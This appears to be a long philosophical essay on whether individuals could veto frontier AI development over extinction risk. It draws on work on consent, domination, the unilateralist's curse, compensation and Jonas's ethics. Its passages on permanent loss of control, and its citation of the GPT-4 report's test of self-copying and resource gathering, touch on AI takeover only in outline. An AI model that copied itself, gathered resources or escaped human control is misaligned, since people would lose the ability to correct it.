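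Even if a rival would have done the same thing, the victim still seems to have a complaint. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither can excuse himself by saying that the other would have killed the man anyway, because then nobody would have wronged him. Five AI companies that each blame the other four are in much the same position.

Fletcher's discussion of excuses suggests that competitive pressure could at most excuse a developer for endangering others, not give it a right to do so. In one American case, a cab driver jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman, although the empty cab endangered a crowd of pedestrians. The court excused him because nobody could fairly expect him to stay. Fletcher stresses that this kind of excuse does not give anyone a right to do the same, and leaves the right of the person at risk intact. Competitive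 pressure is also a weaker excuse, since losing customers is much less frightening than being threatened with a gun.

The companies' predicament is a reason to bind all of them at once. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that, besides the competitors and investors Stuart Russell described, they face President Donald Trump's opposition to a slowdown. An agreement among competitors might also count as an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to UA.News. Amodei now says that only a law can make everyone comply.

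A member of the public who objects to superintelligence presumably objects to anyone building it. If everyone had to respect her objection, no rival could replace a company that stopped. But the veto would be hard to enforce worldwide, and if it bound only American companies, it might do little more than give Chinese companies the lead.

### Living at a company's mercy

People may object to being in someone else's power, as well as to the amount of risk that companies impose and the lack of any similar risk in return. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets and slashed the cars' tyres. One mother, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit, said, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test."

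In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) interpret her as describing domination. They borrow the idea from republican political theory, in which a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with their choices at will. The standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he pleases. Even if the master is very unlikely to interfere, the man still depends on the master's goodwill and may have to flatter him to keep it.

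A risk can wrong someone even if it is small and never causes harm, because it can leave them in another person's power. Maheshwari and Nyholm look for a difference in power, dependence that the weaker party cannot easily escape, and power that the stronger party can use at will and without having to answer for it. Money may not put this right, since the person paid can remain just as much in the other's power.

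Frontier AI fits the first two features closely. A janitor whose employer sends her to clean infected offices can resign, though she may lose a great deal by doing so, but nobody can leave Earth to escape the risks of AI. It is less clear whether the companies' power is arbitrary, because they answer to courts, shareholders and governments to some degree. Anthropic's delay was probably good for the public, but the company chose its length and which research to exempt, and will decide for itself in January whether to extend it. People who are glad of the delay still depend on Anthropic's judgement, and the company may decide differently next time.

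On this view, almost any action might count as domination. Someone throwing a frisbee in a park also puts strangers at slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination always counts against an action, but that the benefits of ordinary activities often outweigh it. Elsewhere, though, they write that domination is likely to make a risk impermissible whatever its benefits. They need to explain when benefits can outweigh domination, because a defender of AI will say that curing diseases is a greater benefit than playing frisbee.

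The objection to domination also only partly supports a veto. Maheshwari and Nyholm recommend giving people at risk a part in the decision, with the means to contest it and to hold the powerful to account. An absolute veto would let one person stop a technology for any reason or none, without having to answer for it. She would then hold arbitrary power over everyone who hoped to benefit, including the sick. Someone who objects to domination should prefer a defeasible veto, under which both developers and objectors have to give reasons to somebody else.

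### The unilateralist's curse

Even if the companies wanted only what is best for humanity, leaving the decision to each of them would be dangerous, because they can make mistakes. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any one member of a group can go ahead with something that affects everybody. If the project is harmful and each member judges it separately, whoever most overestimates its value decides whether it goes ahead. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did, thinking that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

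The arithmetic is simple. Suppose five developers could each start a harmful project, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it good. The chance that a given developer holds back is 0.9, and the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Someone therefore goes ahead 41% of the time, although each developer is right nine times out of ten. In general, with *N* developers and a probability *p* of error, the chance is

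1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With twenty developers it would be 88%.

These numbers are only an illustration. Real developers use similar methods, read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If they always erred together, the chance would fall back to 10%. But commercial pressure probably makes each of them more likely to see a harmful project as good, which would raise the chance.

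A more direct reply is that several companies are building advanced AI, so the decision does not rest on one eccentric whom all the others think mistaken. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that the group able to act may have selected itself, because people who thought a project harmful may never have acquired the means to carry it out. Someone who concluded twenty years ago that superintelligence was too dangerous probably did not found a company to build it, and so is not among the developers to voice dissent.

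### The curse in reverse

Giving everyone a veto would produce the opposite error. Bostrom and colleagues call people who can block something on their own "spoilers". In their example from Norse myth, the goddess Hel agrees to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses, so he has to stay. They also mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution.

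Suppose a project is good, 100 people can each veto it, and each has an independent 10% chance of blocking it by mistake. The chance that nobody blocks it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. If all eight billion people on Earth had a veto, and each had only a one-in-a-billion chance of using it by mistake, somebody would still block the project more than 99.9% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues therefore want people in these situations not to act, or block others from acting, on their own judgement alone. Instead, people might pool their information, follow existing laws, or take a majority vote. In a vote, one person's mistake usually doesn't change the outcome, whether they wrongly support a project or wrongly oppose it. Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote, but they suggest that it may be better to ask millions of people whom a project will affect than only the three who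 could carry it out. Asking the people affected would suit AI, though those who lost the vote would still face a risk they had refused.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* acknowledges that history may not favour its advice to defer to others in the same position. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. An essay entitled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this admission to argue that society has gained from people who acted without its permission. This may well be true of leaks and inventions, but nobody can test it on actions that would have killed everyone, because no one would be left to record the failures.

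The calculation also treats each veto as a judgement about the common good, but some vetoes are not. The woman who refuses to donate a kidney may know that the donation would do more good than harm, so she is not mistaken about the common good. Someone who refuses to let a company risk her life might say the same. The reverse curse shows that if everyone has an absolute right to refuse, almost any project that needs everyone's consent will stop, including the good ones, though it does not show that she is wrong to claim such a right.

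## Harms that cannot be compensated or undone

If a surgeon took the woman's kidney without her permission, she could sue him, and a court might award her a large sum. She might say that no sum makes up for what he did, but she would be alive to receive it. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody could compensate the dead or bring them back.

A harm is non-compensable if no payment would leave the victim as well off as if it had never happened, and irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state. A harm can be one without being the other. If movers destroy a refrigerator by dropping it down the stairs, the harm is irreversible but compensable, because the owner has lost almost nothing once they buy her a new one. If a kidnapper returns a child unhurt after a week, the family is together again, but few parents would agree that any sum had made up for the week. That harm is non-compensable,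 even though the kidnapper reversed the part that mattered most to the parents.

He has not reversed all of it, because nobody can give the parents that week back. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in this strict sense, because time cannot be reversed. A man who plays tennis instead of working never recovers the afternoon. A loss can also be permanent without being serious, like the loss of a wisdom tooth. On one reading that Sunstein considers, irreversibility makes a grave harm worse but leaves a trivial one trivial. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein also counts a loss as irreparable if people can do something about it but not enough, or if outsiders cannot tell whether they have done enough. The kidnapped child's family might be in either position.

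Death cannot be undone or compensated, whether one person dies or everyone does. If these two facts could justify a veto, the case against building advanced AI would be simple.

### Why nobody could pay for extinction

Payment can partly replace permission. Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that people may sometimes cross another person's boundary without asking if they compensate for the damage. If a quarry company cracks a window that it had no reason to think was at risk, and pays for a new one, the homeowner is back where she would have been. She can still complain that nobody asked her, but her complaint is weaker.

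Compensation works only if the victim can receive the money, someone has the money, and an institution can make them pay it. None of these conditions would hold after human extinction.

When someone dies in an accident, the law usually compensates the family, but extinction would leave no family to compensate. Nozick suggested that people could sell a company the right to the payment due on their death. He noted that the company would offer no more than the payment multiplied by the chance that it comes due. If the payment were $10 million and a woman had a one in ten thousand chance of dying on the roads this year, her right to it would be worth up to $1,000. However, a right to compensation for dying in human extinction would sell for nothing, because no company would survive to collect it.

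If AI development killed everyone, the people who owed compensation would be dead along with the victims, and they could not have paid it anyway. At $10 million per death, compensation for eight billion deaths would come to $80 quadrillion, about a million times what Anthropic raised when it listed its shares. In the chapter "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk," Nozick worried about people who impose risks without the money or insurance to cover them, and asked why others should bear the costs of those people's freedom. But he also saw that so many actions increase the risk to others that banning every uninsured risk would leave little of a free society.

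When those responsible for an ordinary danger cannot compensate its victims, other people can, but no society would be left to do so after extinction. Governments let companies run nuclear power stations although no operator could pay for the worst accident, because the state can help the victims. Steigleder similarly requires society to insure everyone against the risky practices he accepts. Those who gain most from a practice must contribute most, and those who bear the most risk must be compensated first.

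The loss of courts also weakens the incentive to be careful. Companies guard against ordinary accidents partly because they expect to pay damages, but if an accident killed everyone, no court would be left to award them. Some legal scholars would therefore make developers pay extra for small accidents that could easily have become much larger. This would give companies a financial reason to prevent catastrophes, but the money would go only to victims of the small accidents.

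If humanity survived but permanently lost control of AI, the victims would be alive to receive compensation, but probably no institution would be strong enough to make anyone pay it. It is also hard to say what payment would restore a lost future to people who no longer ran their own affairs.

### Paying people before the harm

The best reply is that a company could pay people beforehand for bearing the risk. Nozick thought this might be the next best thing when nothing can compensate for a death. Workers in dangerous jobs already receive higher wages whether or not they get hurt. A window cleaner who earns an extra $2,000 a year for working on skyscrapers can spend it on holidays, and if she falls, she has at least received the pay she agreed to. Because the company pays while everyone is alive, the scheme doesn't depend on a victim, payer or court surviving.

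Steigleder accepts bargains like the window cleaner's if the worker understands the danger and agrees freely. He also requires the employer to support the worker and her family if the harm happens, which would be impossible after extinction. Finally, the employer may not use the threat of unemployment to avoid affordable safety measures. A company that paid people to bear the risk from AI instead of spending the money on reducing it would break this last condition.

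People put prices on small chances of irreversible loss, as Sunstein notes in response to writers who find such prices hard to imagine. Economists use these prices to calculate the "value of a statistical life". If a million people each accept $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death, on average one of them dies and the group receives $10 million. American regulators use values of about $10 million or somewhat higher. The name is misleading because each person has only accepted a tiny risk for $10, and none has agreed to die for $10 million.

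At $10 per person, a company could pay everyone on Earth to accept a one-in-a-million chance of extinction for $80 billion, roughly the amount Anthropic raised. At the same rate, a one-in-ten chance would require paying each person $1 million. But people who would accept $10 for the smaller risk may well refuse $1 million for the larger one, without being inconsistent.

Money is useful only to those who survive, and each extra dollar is usually worth less than the one before. Suppose a woman values her present life at 1 and being dead at 0, and a payment would raise the value of her life by *g*. She should accept a chance *p* of death only if

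(1 − *p*)(1 + *g*) ≥ 1, which means *g* ≥ *p*/(1 − *p*).

A tiny improvement is enough to compensate for a tiny risk. But suppose that even unlimited wealth would make her life only 5% better, and that $500,000 would provide half of that improvement. A payment of *c* dollars then improves her life by *g* = 0.05 × *c*/(*c* + 500,000), which gives these prices:

| Chance of death | Price if it simply scaled up | Lowest payment she would accept |
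|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $10 | $10 |
| 1% | $100,000 | about $127,000 |
| 4% | $400,000 | $2.5 million |
| 10% | $1 million | no sum |

Above a risk of about 4.8%, no offer would persuade her. These numbers are invented to illustrate the pattern. But Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, and if he is right, companies are imposing a risk that some people would not accept for any payment.

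Other people would accept it. If money could double the value of someone's life, because she is very poor or needs an expensive treatment, the same formula would let her accept a risk of up to 50%. A company buying permission would therefore pay the poorest people least, the kind of bargain that worried Steigleder. Their acceptance would also leave a neighbour who refused in danger, since a risk to all of humanity includes the people who said no.

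### Whether AI's profits could be the payment

No company has $1 million for everyone on Earth, but AI might make its owners extremely rich, and they could promise everyone a share. The money would arrive only if things went well, but that does not rule out such an offer, because the window cleaner's bonus is also useful to her only while she is alive. If the promised share were large enough, some people might reasonably think the gamble worth taking.

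Nozick proposed that a polluting activity should go on only if those who benefit would be willing to pay enough to compensate those it hurts, and he thought it fairest that they actually pay. Airlines, for instance, would soundproof houses near an airport and compensate the owners for any remaining loss in value. If AI became as profitable as its developers hope, they might be able to compensate people for a small risk in this way.

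At present, though, nobody has promised most of humanity any compensation. Someone who buys shares in an AI company has paid for them, so her profits are not compensation for the danger. Taxes on the companies would mainly benefit people in the few countries that could collect them. A promise to share future profits would be hard to enforce if the companies became powerful enough to ignore courts and governments, which is when people would rely on it most.

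Nozick's complaint about who sets the price applies here too. Suppose a company would pay up to $50,000 for a woman's permission and she would accept no less than $20,000. Any price in between would benefit both of them. If the company can go ahead without asking and pay her $20,000 afterwards, it keeps the whole gain. Nozick called the price they would have agreed on "market compensation", and he thought the best way to discover it was to let them negotiate.

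If people can negotiate an advance payment, however, they can refuse it or hold out for an absurd sum because the whole project depends on them. Each person therefore has a veto if her agreement is necessary, and if it isn't, somebody else sets her price. She would still have less to complain about than if she were paid nothing. The money could matter to someone who objected that the risk was unfair and would have accepted it for a fair share of the gains.

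### Deaths on the road are final too

Nobody can compensate a cyclist killed by a lorry or undo her death. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year. But hardly anyone thinks a cyclist has the right to forbid lorries, even though she would lose as much if a lorry killed her as if a rogue AI did. If harm that cannot be compensated or undone were enough to justify a veto, the problem of paralysis would return.

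A lorry trip puts the cyclist at tiny risk, while AI may put her at a large one. That difference in probability is a good reason to treat the two differently, but the finality of death is not, because death is equally final in both cases. A haulier whose trips each carried a 10% chance of killing her would have no more right to set out than a company that put her at the same risk by training a model.

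Extinction differs from a road death because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. A cyclist's death in a crash cannot be undone either, but the town can still lower the speed limit, rebuild the junction or ban lorries from the street.

Sunstein uses the economic idea of option value to explain why irreversibility matters. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined an authority deciding whether to let loggers clear a redwood forest. It can refuse now and permit logging next year, but it cannot restore the forest once it is cleared. If it expects to learn more in the meantime, it should be willing to give up some benefit to wait.

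Suppose that logging would bring a gain of 100, but that there is a 10% chance that the forest is so valuable that clearing it would mean a loss of 500. Logging now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Suppose also that waiting a year would mean a loss of 10 but reveal which kind of forest it is. The authority would then log only if the forest were the ordinary kind, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80. But if the authority learns nothing during the year, it faces the same gamble, and waiting is worth only 40 − 10 = 30. The value of pausing AI therefore depends heavily on whether people would learn during the pause how to keep control of more capable systems. Researchers who think they can learn this only by building the next model should be less willing to accept a pause than those who think they can still learn plenty from present models.

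Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends extra precautions against both irreversible harms and worst cases, and extinction would be an example of each. Governments accepted a similar idea in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which Sunstein quotes. They agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. By the same principle, not knowing the probabilities would not justify refusing to take precautions against AI.

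But precautions can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein gives the example of replacing coal with nuclear power, which reduces one permanent danger and increases another. Delaying AI could likewise mean permanent losses, because people may die whom earlier AI could have saved. Even where waiting is clearly wise, option value gives a government a reason to delay whether or not anyone has objected. It could also give someone who holds a suspensive veto a good reason to use it, but it does not show that anyone holds such a veto.

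### Dying out and being extinct

Extinction might also be worse than the same number of separate deaths. Philosophers who write about it distinguish the process of dying out from the state of being extinct. Some think that only the process can be bad, because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. These philosophers would see nothing to regret in the end of humanity if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered as a result. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

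Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and their descendants might live for millions of years. If everyone died, everything that people might still have achieved would be lost.

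On the view that only the process of extinction matters, an AI that killed everyone would do the same kind of wrong as a lorry driver who killed a cyclist, about eight billion times over. The process might also be worse than the same number of separate deaths, because people could not comfort one another with the thought that the world would go on, and the last survivors might be desperately lonely, like the narrator of Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*. But an AI that killed everyone at once and without warning would cause neither of these additional harms.

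If Parfit is right, extinction is far worse than all those deaths put together. It is hard to see how this strengthens a living person's veto, because most of the additional loss would not be hers. People who will never exist cannot refuse anything. She could object on their behalf, but then she would be giving an opinion about what is best for the world, and an AI developer could give one too. Counting future lives can also make her refusal seem unimportant. Some philosophers think the future could contain trillions of lives, many of them on other planets or inside computers. Someone with that view who believed that advanced AI made such a future even slightly more likely could conclude that the benefit outweighed the objections of everyone now alive.

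Part of the loss does fall on the living, though. Samuel Scheffler has argued that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last, and that much of what people value would disappear with humanity. When the cyclist dies, she may leave two children, a garden and a half-written history of her village that a friend can finish, but if everybody else dies with her, she loses those too. A parent might take a dangerous job because his wages and life insurance will look after his children, but he could not accept a risk of extinction for that reason, because extinction would kill them too. Nick Bostrom has defined humanity broadly as "Earth-originating intelligent life", so an AI that replaced everyone might count as its continuation, but that would hardly console the parent.

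Each person has a somewhat stronger complaint against a chance of extinction than against an equal chance that only she dies, and how much stronger depends on what she cares about. But this doesn't justify giving her a veto. If a company's work had a one in a trillion trillion chance of causing extinction, she could not reasonably worry about it, even though the loss would be permanent.

A defender of lorries can justify the risk to the cyclist without paying her. She probably travels by road herself, lorries bring her food, and the town will redesign the junction if people keep dying there. These reasons hold even though her death would be permanent. An AI developer cannot tell a member of the public that she imposes the same danger on him, and she may doubt that what she gains from his work is worth her share of the risk. If he cannot justify the risk in these ways, he might still hope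 to compensate her. The permanence of death matters here because he could only pay her in advance, and if she sets the amount, she is free to refuse his offer.

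## Risks that everyone bears, and the combined argument for a limited veto

Hansson's objection that nobody can identify the affected people does not apply to a universal risk, meaning one that falls on every living person and that no one can avoid. A chemical company that wanted permission from everyone a leak might reach could not identify them all, but an AI developer whose system might kill everyone would know that it needed permission from every living person.

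The people on this list also need a say more than the plant's neighbours, who can at least move away. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016) discusses proposals to alter the climate deliberately, for instance by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. He asks how anyone could voluntarily agree to such a scheme when no one can opt out. Agreement would mean more if a refusal could stop the project.

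But the longer the list, the smaller the chance that everyone on it will agree. Deliberate refusals add up just as mistaken vetoes do. If each of eight billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance of universal consent would be about 0.03%. On average eight people would refuse, and one refusal is enough to prevent universal consent. For an even chance of universal consent, each person's chance of refusing would have to be about one in 11.5 billion, which is far lower than the rate at which voters tick the wrong box on a ballot paper.

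In reality people influence one another, so refusals would cluster. If people refused only in blocs of a million, there would be 8,000 blocs, and universal consent would be almost certain at the same odds. But that assumes nobody refuses alone. The calculation is hardly necessary for advanced AI, because the researchers who want a worldwide halt have already refused.

Requiring everyone's consent would also stop projects meant to protect everyone. Suppose astronomers wanted to nudge an asteroid away from Earth. A botched attempt might turn a near miss into a collision, so the mission would put everyone at risk, and a single person could forbid it. Any sensible veto over universal risks must therefore allow a good enough reason to override it.

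### Children and people not yet born

About two billion of the people at risk are children under fifteen. A baby can neither agree nor refuse. If a project needs everyone's consent, it can never go ahead, because there will always be babies who can't give it. If the project needs only that nobody refuses, babies don't count at all. Neither result makes sense, so someone has to represent them.

In medicine, parents usually consent on a child's behalf. They may agree to a dangerous heart operation if she will die without it, but not to the same operation on a healthy child so that surgeons can practise. Their authority depends on what is good for her. A father willing to gamble his own life for a chance of great wealth has no authority to gamble hers, and a healthy child has nearly all of her life to lose. If adults had vetoes, giving parents another for each child would add little, because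 one refusal is enough, but it might change how they used their own. A man alone in Häggström's taxi might tell the driver to jump the bridge, but refuse if his daughter were with him.

Future people are harder to represent. Wong notes that explicit consent to a project with very long-lasting effects would require the agreement of people nobody can ask. If AI caused human extinction, those people would never be born and so would have no complaint. But if humanity survived and permanently lost control of its future, later generations would live with the result.

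In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) pointed out that elected governments answer only to people who already exist. "The non-existent has no lobby", he wrote, and by the time future people can complain, those who wronged them will be dead.

A living person who objected on behalf of future people could only guess what they would want. An official guardian might do better. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations who advises public bodies but cannot stop them.

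### Agreeing to something nobody understands

Even if everyone on the list were an adult with time to answer, nobody could tell them what they were agreeing to, because nobody knows what superintelligence would do. *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships* (Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn, 2016) discusses the same difficulty with nanomaterials, substances engineered at a tiny scale whose effects on health are poorly known. It argues that uncertainty does not rule out informed consent, but calls for an open conversation about what nobody knows yet. It points out that medicine often lacks solid knowledge too. Many drugs turn out to have unexpected side effects after they go on sale, and volunteers in drug trials know even less about what they are taking.

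They are right that someone can knowingly accept an unknown risk. But a volunteer who feels ill can drop out, and the trial exposes only the people who joined it. Spruit and colleagues acknowledge that consent does not suit collective exposure, and they limit their proposal to workers and customers.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks consent justifies less than people suppose, even in medicine. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, O'Neill (2001) argues that people consent to a particular description of what will happen, and that their consent does not automatically extend to the consequences. A man who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean for him has not consented to receiving the bad news. Similarly, someone might vote for "advanced AI with strong safeguards" without agreeing to what would follow if the safeguards failed. O'Neill doubts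 that more information would solve this, because people already get more fine print than they have time to read.

Ignorance undermines consent more than it undermines refusal. A taxi passenger who does not know how wide a gap is cannot give the driver informed permission to jump it, but he can still refuse. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the patient's reason is foolish. Jonas thought that when people cannot foresee where a powerful technology will lead, their ignorance is "itself a reason for responsible restraint".

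The patient, however, mostly harms herself if she is mistaken. If a woman blocked all work on advanced AI because she wrongly believed that chatbots cause cancer, everyone who might have benefited from that work would lose out. O'Neill's doubts about complex information apply to informed dissent as much as to informed consent. When a refusal binds eight billion other people, they can fairly ask for a reason, and someone has to judge whether that reason is good enough.

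### Consent that nobody has given

Since nobody can collect explicit consent from everyone, some writers have looked for a substitute, and Wong examines two. One is implied consent, which is inferred from what people have accepted elsewhere. For example, if people put up with a certain risk of dying on the roads, one might conclude that they accept an equal risk from a new technology.

Wong finds several problems with this. It assumes that someone can measure both risks on the same scale, although geoengineering involves dangers whose probabilities nobody knows. It assumes that people apply the same values in the market as elsewhere, and that these values don't change. It also lets whoever does the measuring decide what other people have agreed to. With AI, a company might infer the public's consent from traffic statistics.

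Hypothetical consent means what people would agree to under certain conditions, for instance if they were fully rational and bargained on fair terms. The obvious objection is that nobody has actually agreed. A defender can answer that the fairness of the conditions justifies the decision, but Wong points out that the consent then adds nothing, because one could appeal to fairness directly. He also doubts that people with very different ideas of a good life could all accept the same conditions when a project might change what human life is like. Advanced AI raises that doubt at least as strongly as geoengineering does.

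Neither substitute gives anyone a veto, because a person cannot refuse consent that somebody else has inferred or imagined for her. Wong does not think this settles the matter. He argues that people who insist on explicit consent often assume that a decision is legitimate only if those subject to it take part in making it. Someone who prefers representative democracy might accept a decision by legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected. Häggström's proposal of elections centred on AI risk is close to this second view, but no institution represents everyone whom advanced AI puts at risk.

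Wong also sets aside another reason for consent, one that matters more when the risk is deadly. People may owe a justification to each person they endanger, even when the decision to go ahead was legitimate. If a parliament properly elected by everyone voted to let the roulette player fire at his sleeping neighbour, the neighbour would still have a complaint about the danger itself, not the voting procedure.

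### Jonas's rule against gambling with humanity

Hans Jonas thought that some gambles were wrong no matter who agreed to them. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979 in German, 1984 in English), he set the rule that nobody may ever make the existence or the essence of humanity "a stake in the hazards of action". Dinneen (2014) quotes the rule and explains the reasoning behind it in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*. Since Jonas wanted "genuine" human life to continue, not just human bodies, the rule plausibly covers a permanent loss of control as well as extinction.

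He was this strict because he thought people's power to act had grown faster than their ability to predict the consequences. When forecasts about a technology conflict, he therefore wanted the gloomy ones to take priority. He also thought people had a duty to imagine possible catastrophes vividly, and called this the "heuristics of fear". He believed people know what they don't want much sooner than what they want, so they discover what they value by seeing it threatened.

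The holder of a veto can choose not to use it, but Jonas's rule is a duty that would bind AI developers even if all eight billion people told them to go ahead. An essay in Philosophy World Democracy notes that he wanted responsibility for the future not to depend on rights, and therefore not on reciprocity. His model was a parent caring for a newborn, who can give nothing back. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of his book in the Claremont Review of Books, considers what would follow if our descendants did not mind losing their dignity. Jonas answered that their failure to protest would be the gravest accusation against us, because what matters is what we owe them, not what they want.

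On this view, nobody needs to object on behalf of babies or the unborn, because the duty to protect them applies whether or not they object. But a person who objects on her own behalf gets no special standing either. If the government decides that a project does not put humanity's existence at risk, she has no further right to refuse it.

Jonas had trouble proving his rule. Kant's test of whether everyone could act on a principle without contradiction did not help, because the idea of humanity ending is not contradictory. Jonas tried to derive the rule from nature instead. He argued that because living things strive to stay alive, existence is better than non-existence, and so humans, the only creatures capable of responsibility, must protect life. Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, finds this argument problematic because it seems to assume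 the value it is meant to establish and draws on religious ideas that Jonas wanted to do without. In 1972 Jonas had written that only awe of the sacred carries an "unqualified veto" that does not depend on calculating consequences, and that religion could no longer be called on to supply it.

The lack of a proof may not matter much, because most people would agree, without any metaphysics, that nobody should gamble with the whole of humanity for a modest gain. The word "never" in Jonas's rule is a bigger problem. Häggström points out that each time he crosses a street, he has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. Taken literally, Jonas's rule would forbid him to cross. It would also forbid the asteroid mission, and perhaps leaving the asteroid alone.

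A rule that applies regardless of what people want also needs someone to enforce it against their wishes. Jonas wondered whether only a benign tyranny could impose the sacrifices that the environment required, and some critics have called him an authoritarian. Dinneen thinks Jonas meant these passages to frighten readers into changing voluntarily while they still could. Even on that kinder reading, Jonas offers the public protection but no say, and an individual veto would give them one.

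### The combined argument

A case for giving people that say can be put together from the points made so far:

1. A person may forbid others to expose her to a grave risk, unless one of the standard reasons against vetoes applies.
2. Each of those reasons depends on a condition: that people expose one another to similar risks, that each of them benefits, that someone can compensate the victims, or that nobody can identify them in advance.
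3. When a few people impose a risk on everyone else, who do not return it and whom nobody could compensate, none of these conditions holds.
4. Advanced AI poses a risk of human extinction that fits this description.
5. Each person may therefore forbid the development of advanced AI.

Vanishingly small probabilities have to be excluded, or one person could forbid anything with a conceivable chance of ending the world.

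The argument has some appeal because it explains why a pedestrian cannot forbid driving even though the sleeping neighbour can forbid roulette, and because it would not paralyse anyone's daily life. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is negligible will reject the fourth premise, but the argument also has problems for people who accept that premise.

The most serious problem is that rebutting the reasons against a veto does not supply a reason for one. Suppose a man wants to forbid his sister's wedding, and the family tells him that he is too young to judge and hardly knows the groom. Even if he is forty and the groom's oldest friend, he can't forbid the wedding, because nothing gave him that power.

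A defender can reply that the person at risk is not like the brother. Most people already think that the neighbour may forbid the roulette player to fire. Philosophers gave up a general right against risk because it would have meant that nobody could drive to work, not because it seemed baseless. The original reason for the right still applies in cases where it would not have such extreme consequences.

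This is a good reply, but the reason it restores comes from cases in which the person taking the risk gains almost nothing. An ambulance driver racing to a heart attack also endangers healthy pedestrians who may never need him, and hardly anyone thinks one of them could forbid the journey. The woman who keeps her kidney can refuse even to save a life, but the surgeon wants to use her body, whereas the driver has no use for the pedestrians. AI developers resemble the driver, since the danger to the public is a side effect of their work. The roulette case therefore supports at most a defeasible veto, which a sufficiently important purpose could override. The ambulance adds only a tiny risk, though, and a driver who had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone he passed would need a far better reason than one patient.

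The list of reasons against vetoes may also be incomplete. Philosophers compiled it by thinking about cars, factories and hospitals, so they had little cause to look for reasons peculiar to a risk that everyone bears. One such reason is that universal consent is nearly impossible to get. A surgeon needs permission from one patient, but an AI developer would need it from eight billion people. When everyone bears the risk, it is easy to know whom to ask, but getting them all to agree is a worse difficulty.

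Another gap is that each person might gain on balance from a risk that a few people create, even if it falls on everyone and cannot be compensated. If a company had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction and a good chance of curing most cancers, a typical member of the public would probably be better off if it went ahead. The third premise is true only if people do not gain enough to make the risk worthwhile, and people disagree about that because they have different estimates of the danger and the benefits. If each person judges this for herself, every objector keeps her veto, but if someone else judges it for her, she can lose her veto without changing her mind.

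It is also hard to confine the argument to risks that everyone bears. Suppose that a few owners of a chemical plant expose 500 villagers to a 1% chance of death. The villagers do not endanger the owners, and nobody could compensate the dead. It would be odd to let the villagers forbid advanced AI but not the plant. Unlike people endangered by AI, they can move away, and if they die, others will survive to close the plant, but neither difference is much help to a villager who cannot afford to move. If the villagers also have a veto, we again have to say how small a risk must be before they lose it, and Holm thought nobody had answered that question.

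### What else people could forbid

One way to judge this kind of defeasible veto is to consider what it would have let people stop in the past, or would let them stop now.

The first nuclear test fits the description closely. A small group of officials and physicists exposed everyone to whatever chance there was of igniting the atmosphere. Nobody else could have imposed a similar risk in return, and if the atmosphere had ignited, there would have been no one left to compensate. Häggström quotes the physicists' admission that their reassuring argument lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". He calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, though he distrusts such sums when the probabilities become very small. By the same reasoning, even a slight doubt would have justified some further work in 1945, when the world's population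 was smaller.

An objector could therefore have forbidden the test until the physicists had settled the question. They would have found that ignition was impossible, and the objection would have lapsed. The delay would have had a drawback, because the war with Japan was still going on, but this seems a welcome result on the whole. In practice, however, the veto would have been useless, because nobody can refuse a risk that the government is keeping secret, so a veto of this kind would have to include a duty to tell people about the danger.

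Häggström compares the physicists' caution to that in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources without human help, and added that more research was needed. The comparison is limited because physicists could settle the question about the atmosphere by studying nuclear reactions, but no calculation shows what a new AI system will do.

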